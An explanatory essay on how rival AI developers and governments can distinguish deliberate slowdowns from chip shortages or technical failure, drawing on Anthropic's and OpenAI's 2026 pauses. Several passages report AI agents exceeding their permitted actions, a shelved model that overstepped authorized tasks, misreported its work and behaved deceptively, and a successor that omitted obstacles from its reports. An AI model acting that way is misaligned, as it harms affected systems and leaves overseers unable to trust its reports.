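# Telling deliberate AI restraint apart from technical failure or resource constraints

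## What a rival can see when an AI developer slows down

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers and staff, and their governments regard a lead in AI as a matter of national power, so the companies and governments watch their rivals' progress closely. Sometimes a company's next model comes late or improves on the last one by less than people expected, or its chief executive announces a delay. Here, "slowdown" means any such fall in a developer's or a country's visible rate of progress, whatever the cause.

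Rivals then have to judge why the other side slowed down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had put off training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. That may be true, but a late delivery of chips or a disappointing experiment could have caused the same delay, and a competitor reading the announcement had no direct way to check.

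### What a developer can slow

AI companies depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run their models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The chips feed data through the model, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months.

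In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text across an enormous dataset and picks up its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers group reinforcement learning with other late-stage work as "post-training".

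Pretraining and reinforcement learning can use the same chips, so a company that postpones pretraining can use the idle chips for reinforcement learning on a model it already has. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's announcement to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its compute on post-training them. In that case, the "delay" would be an ordinary point in the development cycle. Nobody in the thread could rule this out. One reply argued that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't help a rival judge from the timing whether a pause is deliberate.

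A developer can slow down by training models more slowly, by holding back a finished model, or by cutting investment in the chips, buildings and staff that later models will need. The effects of each reach the public at very different times.

A rival sees a training delay months later, when a model that would have existed does not. A release delay is visible at once, but the company may keep using the finished model in-house, including for research on the next one. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter essay hostile to Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. A cut in investment can take the longest to appear, because this year's models run on chips ordered earlier. Investment may not reveal a short training pause either, because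 a company that stops a training run for a few weeks has no particular reason to cancel a data center.

A developer can slow one part of its work while continuing the rest. Anthropic's delay affected pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 had gone on sale on September 22 and two more models on November 9, so a customer would not have noticed a gap. UA.News adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and that Amodei expected this to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

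### What shows and what stays hidden

Outsiders have five main kinds of evidence. Releases are the plainest, since anyone can note the date and try the product. Researchers also test released models on a fixed set of problems and compare their scores with those of earlier models. Prices provide some evidence, because a developer short of compute may charge more or ration use, though strong demand would have the same effect. Companies also make statements in essays, safety reports and legal filings. Finally, they build data centers, which are hard to hide from planning authorities or satellites, but a finished data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

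A rival can give more weight to statements that carry legal risk if they are false. Tech Trenches found the pretraining delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, which described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches distrusts nearly everything else about the announcement but accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries that risk. Share prices are a poorer guide. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence that investors saw no cost in the delay.

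Outsiders normally cannot see training in progress, the models a company keeps for its own use, or how it divides its chips among jobs. They also cannot see the plan, and a delay can only be measured against an intended date. Tech Trenches objects that, in Anthropic's case, outsiders did not know the original November date and will not see pretraining begin.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, which made clearer how much can go on out of sight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned of, with training runs that ended in July, August–September and September–October. On August 19, Siegler (2026) wrote of the leading companies in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*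 that "we're sort of paused?", comparing the moment to a motor race under a yellow flag. Anthropic had finished the first of those training runs the month before and was still working on the second or had just completed it.

Siegler was describing a whole field and METR examined one company, so their accounts do not strictly contradict each other, but the outside view missed a lot. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models contradict that account. Counting chips would not have helped either, because METR confidently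 ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A rival largely lacks the kinds of data behind METR's estimate. According to thezvi, METR had test scores for internal models, records of how efficiently each generation of methods used compute, compute figures for the different kinds of training, headcounts, the company's spending on its own AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic still turned down a small number of requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially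 sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or methods that would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, but they cautioned that their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more detailed information. If people with that much access kept revising their view of what might limit a company, a rival working from a list of release dates should treat its own view as tentative.

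The companies are in the same position toward each other. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. That would give outsiders another sign to observe, though they would still be relying on OpenAI's own measurements.

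### Five explanations

An observer who sees a slowdown has roughly five accounts of it to choose from.

- Restraint: the actor could have gone faster and chose not to.
- Resource constraint: a lack of chips, power, money or staff forced the slowdown.
- Technical failure or scaling limit: a model or method did not work as intended, or more computation, data or training stopped producing worthwhile gains.
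- Concealment: the work continues out of sight while visible progress slows.
- Self-serving restraint: the actor chose to slow down, but did so to gain an advantage over its rival and not to reduce a danger they share.

A slowdown can have more than one cause. A company that is waiting for chips anyway gives up very little by announcing a safety pause, and it may also sincerely want the pause. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed failures of its own safeguards, so they involved both a technical fault and a decision. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious. A rival that insists on a single cause will often be wrong.

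### Capability, intention and the reply

The explanations for a slowdown differ in what they imply about the developer's capability and intentions. A resource constraint or technical failure limits what the developer can do. A developer exercising restraint could go faster but has decided not to. One concealing its progress can do more than it shows and intends to hide this.

A developer's intentions are harder to observe than its resources, and they can change in an afternoon, whereas a data center takes far longer to build. CSET, a research center at Georgetown, published a policy brief on how governments and companies might credibly reveal their intentions in AI, and warned that miscalculation becomes more likely as they compete to deploy more capable systems. Its main suggestion is to use costly signals, which are acts that an actor with other intentions would lose too much by imitating.

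A rival needs to know why a developer has slowed down so that it can decide what to do next. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Because his claim is about China's intentions, a Chinese slowdown would test it only if Washington could tell why the slowdown had happened.

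Restraint lasts as long as the reason for it does. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. A rival that responds to genuine restraint by slowing down too takes a fairly small risk, and may give the other side a reason to keep holding back. A resource constraint ends when the chips or the power arrive, regardless of what the rival does, so a rival that slowed down in response has lost time. A technical failure ends when somebody finds the fix, which could be next week. A scaling limit could last for years, and the rival may hit it too if both use similar methods.

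If a developer is concealing its work, it may not have slowed down at all, and slowing down in response is the most dangerous reply a rival can make. Self-serving restraint is an intermediate case. The developer really has slowed down, but it will speed up again once that serves its interests better, quite possibly just when its rival has adjusted to the slower pace.

AI developers' leads are short enough that a rival's mistake about a slowdown can do harm. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues only for slowing down, so a rival that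 took his announcement for a full stop would have misread his stated intention.

Bayes's rule gives the arithmetic for weighing two explanations against each other. The observer starts from a prior, the probability it gives an explanation before seeing the new evidence, and then asks for the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under the other. In odds form:

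odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Much of what a rival can see is about as likely whether or not a developer is deliberately holding back, so it barely changes the odds that the developer is. A company that was holding back would announce a safety delay, but one that was short of chips or working in secret might well announce the same thing. Anthropic's redactions are no more decisive, because a developer that sincerely wanted the whole field to slow down would have good reason to keep its fastest methods unpublished, and so would one that only wanted to win.

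## What counts as deliberate restraint

Calling a slowdown restraint is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. Three conditions make the claim specific enough to argue about: the developer could have continued the work, knew that it could, and would have continued if its stated reason for stopping had not existed.

A delay caused by a shortage doesn't count as deliberate restraint, because the company must have been able to proceed. Without this requirement, any company waiting for chips could make its delay count as restraint by issuing a press release about safety.

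"Could" has to mean that the company had the means, even if its own rules forbade using them. A company can change its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, and that it softened this language in February. If a self-imposed rule counted as an inability, a company could never show restraint by following its own safety policy. A court order does count as an inability, because the company can't withdraw it.

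The developer also has to know that continuing is an option. Suppose engineers end a training run because its scores have stopped rising, then find a month later that a bug in the scoring program had hidden the improvement. The company could have continued, but it stopped by mistake rather than choosing to hold back. A harder case is a company that gives up a run that would have failed, though nobody knew it. Strictly, this is not restraint, since there was no progress to give up, but a rival learns as much about the company's intentions as if the run had been sound.

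Without the condition about the reason, every gap in a schedule would count as deliberate restraint. A developer that has finished one model and not yet begun the next knows it could start at once, but it is only between projects. On LessWrong, Archimedes raised this possibility about Anthropic's delay. The condition also identifies self-serving restraint that a developer presents as a safety measure, because the developer would have stopped even without the safety concern.

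### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice between July and October 2026, both times after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond what they were permitted to do.

The July incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that on July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The paper described the pause in the past tense, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported on September 1 that this run had restarted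 on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after another incident on September 20, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In an October 23 statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and in-house use of those models on October 1.

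The best evidence that OpenAI could have continued is its own data on its chip use in August. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is critical if, for instance, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI then restricted Astra to higher-security research environments.

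OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% across the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of those chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A shortage can't explain the Astra drop, because OpenAI had chips it could have used for Astra and used them for other models. Doing so also avoided much of the cost of leaving them idle. OpenAI's methods can't have failed very badly either, since it released Astra within a month.

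OpenAI almost certainly knew it could continue. After the July incident, its staff reviewed the paused jobs one at a time and decided which could safely resume.

The reason is harder to establish. OpenAI had already planned its largest run, which suggests it would otherwise have gone ahead. It restarted the run after meeting requirements it had described in public. The "critical" threshold was already part of OpenAI's framework, so the company did not have to invent a reason afterwards. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman says the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran its safety work.

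When one company pauses, a similar company that continues is the closest we can get to observing what would have happened without the pause. Axios reports that, in the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. This suggests that a leading developer could find a way to justify continuing, but the comparison is loose because the two companies had different models and safeguards.

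Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The chip figures are more trustworthy than the explanations because they don't make the company look good. In August, OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to research, but according to numbers it published three weeks later, the restrictions on Astra hardly reduced the total amount of training.

### What outsiders could have seen

A rival without access to OpenAI's systems depended on the company's announcements for almost everything, and some of them came late.

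| What OpenAI did | When | When outsiders could read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | After the July incident | August 18 |
| Moved chips from Astra to other models | The week after August 7 | September 6 |
| Restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run | August 28 | September 1 |
| Paused training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 | By September 27 |
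| Resumed training | October 1 | October 23 |

A rival watching only the launch of OpenAI's new model would have concluded that the company was speeding up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model was going out to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 16 days after the company disclosed its pause, with wider access in the following days. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported OpenAI's claim that the model probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

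OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but that the larger runs it held back the longest were for future versions. Delaying those runs could not have affected the model that went on sale in September, and any effect on a later model would have been hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

Even a rival that could have measured the activity of OpenAI's chips would have had trouble detecting the summer pause in August. The July shutdown sharply reduced reinforcement-learning compute, but after August 7 the chips had moved to other models and the total was almost the same. There was hardly any visible slowdown in progress before OpenAI announced the pause.

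The announcements also lost detail as they spread. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its policy newsletter, that the August step was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, left out those limits. A rival that relied on headlines would have credited OpenAI with more restraint than it had claimed.

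In October the timing error went the other way. Anyone relying on OpenAI's last public statement would have gone on believing that the pause was in force for 22 days after training resumed. The pause itself had lasted 11 days. The silence might not have been deliberate concealment, since OpenAI's tests had found flaws in other people's software and it may have been waiting until the makers could fix them. Whatever the reason, a rival that had slowed down in response to the pause would have lost three weeks.

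### Pause or repair

OpenAI's September pause could have been an ordinary repair, like any software company taking a system offline to fix a serious fault and then switching it back on. OpenAI's tests found weaknesses "that required repairs", according to the statement in The Tribune, and the company resumed training after making the repairs.

The three conditions are not sufficient, because a routine repair can satisfy them all. OpenAI could probably have continued its training runs on September 21, knew that it could, and would have done so if the incident had not happened. The same is true of a factory owner who stops a machine that has started to smoke. The two cases differ in who would have suffered if the work had continued. The factory owner stops to avoid ruining the machine. A developer shows restraint when continuing would have served its own interests well enough and the danger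 was mainly to other people.

The pause is evidence of restraint only after the point when a developer that cared solely about its own speed and profit would have resumed. Even that developer would surely have stopped for a while, since agents that interfere with other organizations' systems bring lawsuits and may damage the company's own research.

By this standard the shutdown of July 20 was mostly repair, but the hold on the largest run went beyond repair. OpenAI says it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly after the July incident, yet it held the run until August 28 while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior. During the hold, it began to require stronger evidence of alignment, which means that a model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for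 models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company that only wanted to restore its training service would not obviously have used that much computing power on monitoring.

OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. On a less generous reading, then, some of the August work was overdue, and a company doesn't deserve much credit for restraint when it stops to install something it should have had already.

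The September pause is harder to classify. It covered the most capable models generally, although the incident had involved one research model, and OpenAI used the time to have its own agents search for further weaknesses. The pause's scope and this search both went beyond a minimal repair. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and outsiders do not know how many of those days the repairs took and could not confirm that the repairs had worked. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organizations had not verified this.

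A pause of a week or two is well within the normal delays of a software project, so it gives a rival only weak evidence of anything unless the company reports what it did with the time.

### A model that failed its safety tests

On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and for telling users what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

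This looks like a technical failure. OpenAI wanted an agent that could complete complicated tasks alone and report on them honestly, but the training produced one that overstepped its instructions and sometimes misreported what it had done. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts would consider that a product defect, regardless of any concern about public safety. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company intended to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. Developers often do this with unsatisfactory models.

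Other evidence points to deliberate restraint. The model ran, and in some respects it was better than the one on sale. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain saying that it had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI could have sold it with a warning or with fewer permissions. Instead, it held the model back on the eve of its developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI had also set its own standard for release, and a company with a lower standard would have released the model.

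The next release gives some evidence on this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. According to the card, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says OpenAI was still looking into the cause.

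That fault resembles one of the two that Jain had cited against GPT-6.1. If OpenAI was willing to sell a model with such a fault in November, it could probably have sold one in October, which makes the September decision look more like a choice. It also raises the suspicion that OpenAI had lowered its standard for release. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. But the standard may not have changed. Leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 may have been much better at staying within its authorized tasks. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to choose between these explanations.

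GPT-6.1 is best described as a case of both technical failure and deliberate restraint. The model fell short because training failed to produce the behavior OpenAI wanted, and it stayed off the market because OpenAI decided not to sell it in that condition. How much credit the decision deserves depends on how bad the model was. A developer that cared only about profit would also have withheld a model that constantly misled its customers, but perhaps not one that did so occasionally.

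The mixture matters in practice to a rival. OpenAI still had the model and its improvements, so its capability had not fallen back to that of GPT-6 Astra, but it had not yet combined those improvements with behavior it was willing to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived seven weeks after the shelving, sooner than a rival would have expected if it had assumed either a persistent technical obstacle or a long abstention.

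### When either of two reasons would have been enough

The condition about the reason can fail when a developer has more than one. OpenAI named two in August, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. Suppose that either alone would have led it to hold its largest run. If one had been absent, OpenAI would still have held the run because of the other. Taken literally, the but-for test then implies that neither reason explains the hold.

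Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined. A legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The solution is to imagine that none of the developer's stated reasons existed. If OpenAI would have gone ahead had there been neither the incident nor the cyber evidence, the hold passes the test. Whether each reason would have been enough by itself is a separate question. Two reasons may also be sufficient only in combination, in which case removing either one would have let the work continue.

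Dates and scope can help distinguish the reasons. The July 20 shutdown came more than two weeks before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so the conclusion did not cause it. The August 7 restrictions applied to Astra specifically and left researchers free to use the chips for other models, which fits a worry about Astra's abilities better than a worry about the research systems in general. The hold on the largest run is the part of the summer slowdown for which OpenAI plausibly had both reasons.

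Failing to tell the two reasons apart matters little to a rival when both concern safety, but it matters more when one is a shortage. A developer that sincerely wants a safety pause but has no chips to train with doesn't meet the ability condition. If it then gets the chips and still doesn't start training, the pause counts as restraint from that day on, even though an outsider would notice no change.

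Legal and political pressure is an intermediate case, because the developer can still choose but has more to lose from one of the options. Asianet Newsable notes that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was facing a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had asked for an injunction against new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Withholding a model that week may have helped OpenAI with the court and the senators, even if its safety staff would have insisted on it anyway.

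The same financial interest could lead a company to rush a model out or to hold it back. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI had put its listing off until the next year. Investors like new products, but a scandal shortly before a listing would be very expensive.

Overdetermination affects a rival's forecast as well as its judgment of motives, because when either of two reasons is enough to stop a developer, removing only one won't restart the work. For example, a court ruling in OpenAI's favor would not have put GPT-6.1 on sale if the safety staff still objected, and a better test score might not have either if the company's lawyers were holding it back.

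It also limits what the rival can infer about the next occasion. If OpenAI would have shelved the model for legal reasons alone, the rival learns little about what OpenAI would do with a similar model when under less pressure. A rival learns most when the developer holds back even though all the other pressures favor release. In September, the developer conference and Anthropic's launch favored release, while the lawsuit and the hearing favored caution, and outsiders had no good way to tell which weighed more.

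## Shortages of chips and power as an explanation

Most AI developers would like to do more than their chips allow. A rival investigating a slowdown should therefore expect to find a shortage, even when the developer slowed down on purpose. The rival then has to judge whether the shortage was severe enough to cause the slowdown, and how much the shortage should change its view of the developer's motives.

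### How a shortage slows a developer

A shortage of compute usually forces a company to choose between jobs and rarely stops it from working. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that the electricity for an AI chip costs much less than the chip, so owners keep their chips running and decide only what to run on them. A chip training the next model can't answer customers' questions at the same time. The value of the job the company gives up is the opportunity cost.

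The company also decides which parts of its business go short. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, missed investors' growth expectations in one recent quarter. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the chips that came online over two quarters. Microsoft had given many of them to its own products and researchers. Someone looking only at Azure would have seen a slowdown and might have blamed weak demand.

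Money can't quickly fix a shortage of chips or memory, because the factories that make them take years to build. The chairman of SK Hynix, a large memory-chip maker, said in June 2026 that the memory shortage could last until 2030, according to a briefing carried with The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster*. His company planned to double its capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that in April Anthropic was considering designing its own chips because of the shortage. Designing an advanced chip costs around half a billion dollars, and Anthropic did not yet have a team to do it.

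The industry measures large amounts of compute by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt could power about 750,000 American homes. In an April memo to investors, OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, three times its 2024 capacity, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI also expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. The Anthropic figures are a competitor's estimates, from a document meant to impress investors.

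Customers notice when a company can't serve them all, because the service fails at busy times, or the company raises prices and limits each person's use. Subscriptions are affected first, because subscribers pay the same fee for light and heavy use. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude's tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A company short of chips has a strong reason to keep its most expensive model out of such a plan.

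These traces are good evidence that demand has outrun supply but poor evidence that training has slowed. Kim found Claude often unusable in April because of high demand. Anthropic had just announced annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast can have the same constant outages whether it gives its training runs every chip they need or diverts some of those chips to serve customers.

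A lack of electricity mostly delays later models. A developer can't use its chips until the building has power, so a delay at a planned site reduces the compute available a year or more later. Such delays are easy to spot. In April 2026, OpenAI paused its Stargate data-center project in the United Kingdom, blaming energy costs and regulation, and said it would resume when conditions improved. OpenAI lacked power at a price it was willing to pay. The Decoder reported the pause in the same article as OpenAI's claim to investors that it led in compute, so a delayed site doesn't mean that a developer is short of chips today.

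Export controls create a shortage by law. The United States restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese developer can't legally get around that by paying more. It can buy weaker chips that the rules permit, use Chinese ones, or rent computers abroad. Weaker chips slow the work because a training run needs more of them and they use more electricity for the same computation. Switching to a different maker's chips also means rewriting and testing software. The evidence of this kind of shortage is that companies use inferior chips when they would rather have better ones.

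Unlike an ordinary shortage, a shortage caused by U.S. rules can also end when Washington changes them. If American officials see a Chinese slowdown, their own policy may have caused it.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it would not put the model on general sale. Instead, under a program called Project Glasswing, it offered access to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. There were about 50 of these organizations, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. No developer had delayed the general release of a major language model over fears for society since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

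Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests, gives Mythos Preview's hacking ability as the main reason. The model could find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could work out without human help how to exploit them. An attacker with that ability could break into systems before anyone had written a fix. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and Anthropic donated $100 million of access to the model so that organizations could check their software.

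People outside the company confirmed part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model early, found that it completed expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could do those tasks before April 2025. But the systems it attacked lacked many of the defenses found in real networks. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Center, compares the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, says many of his colleagues regard Mythos as roughly what they had expected. Both men still consider Mythos a significant advance. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the risks were credible and that giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

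Anthropic notes in the report that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model. That the company went further than its own rules is some evidence that it withheld the model deliberately. But it also left outsiders with no published standard to check the decision against, whereas they had one later when OpenAI restricted Astra.

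Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession*, published on the day of the announcement, that the main constraint was hardware and that Anthropic had built a model it couldn't afford to run. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made the case more fully the following week. He argued that Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and that giving subscribers access to Mythos would have made the shortage much worse. Selling to a limited number of large organizations, in his account, let the company serve customers who were able and willing to pay.

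Thompson saw a further commercial benefit in having fewer customers. It gives competitors fewer opportunities to collect a model's answers for distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He still took the danger seriously. He supported using Mythos to find and fix flaws, and thought a later model would pose the threat if this one did not.

The compute explanation soon appeared in several places, which made it look better supported than it was. OpenAI's memo to investors cited an analysis by Thompson suggesting that a lack of compute might have influenced the limited release. Ghaffary reported on the memo for Bloomberg in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, and The Decoder then summarized that report. All three were repeating Thompson's inference, and OpenAI, as a competitor, had a commercial interest in doing so.

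The Decoder also mentioned speculation that Mythos had ten trillion parameters (weights), which would make it very expensive to run. The guess was based partly on Elon Musk's remarks about a different company's model. Ghaffary writes that Anthropic had struggled at times in recent months to keep its services online. These outages are better evidence than the guess about size, because customers experienced them directly.

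### Explaining away

Suppose the critics were right about the shortage. It is tempting to conclude that the safety explanation was false, but that doesn't follow.

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle. When people judge what caused a behavior, they give one cause less credit if they can see another plausible cause. If a shop assistant praises your taste, for example, you discount the praise because the assistant wants a sale. Probability theory has a matching result, called explaining away. Even if two causes are unrelated, once you have seen an effect that either could have produced, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Kelley's principle describes how people reason, and probability theory can be used to work out how much they should discount a cause.

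To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 200 developers each have a powerful new model. Each developer has a 30% chance of being unwilling to release its model on safety grounds (a "safety choice") and, independently, a 50% chance of being short of compute. A developer withholds its model if either or both apply, and otherwise releases it.

| | Short of compute | Not short of compute |
|---|---|---|
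| Safety choice | 30 withhold | 30 withhold |
| No safety choice | 70 withhold | 70 release |

Before the developer acts, the probability of a safety choice is 30%. Then it withholds the model. That rules out the 70 developers that release, leaving 130, of which 60 made a safety choice. The probability rises to 60/130, or 46%. In symbols:

P(choice | withheld) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

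Suppose a reliable source now confirms that the developer was short of compute. That leaves the 100 developers in the left-hand column, all of which withhold. Thirty of them made a safety choice, so the probability of a safety choice goes back to 30%. If the source had instead shown no shortage, only the 30 developers at the top right would remain, and a safety choice would be certain.

So a confirmed shortage removes the support that the withholding gave to the safety explanation, and the probability of that explanation returns to what it was before the withholding was considered, but no lower. If a critic proves that Anthropic was short of chips, the limited release by itself is not evidence for or against Anthropic's caution. Any other evidence of caution, such as the company's past conduct or the results of the hacking tests, counts for as much as it did before.

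The 30% is the probability that the developer would have held the model back for safety. This isn't quite the probability of restraint, because a company with no chips to run its model doesn't meet the ability condition.

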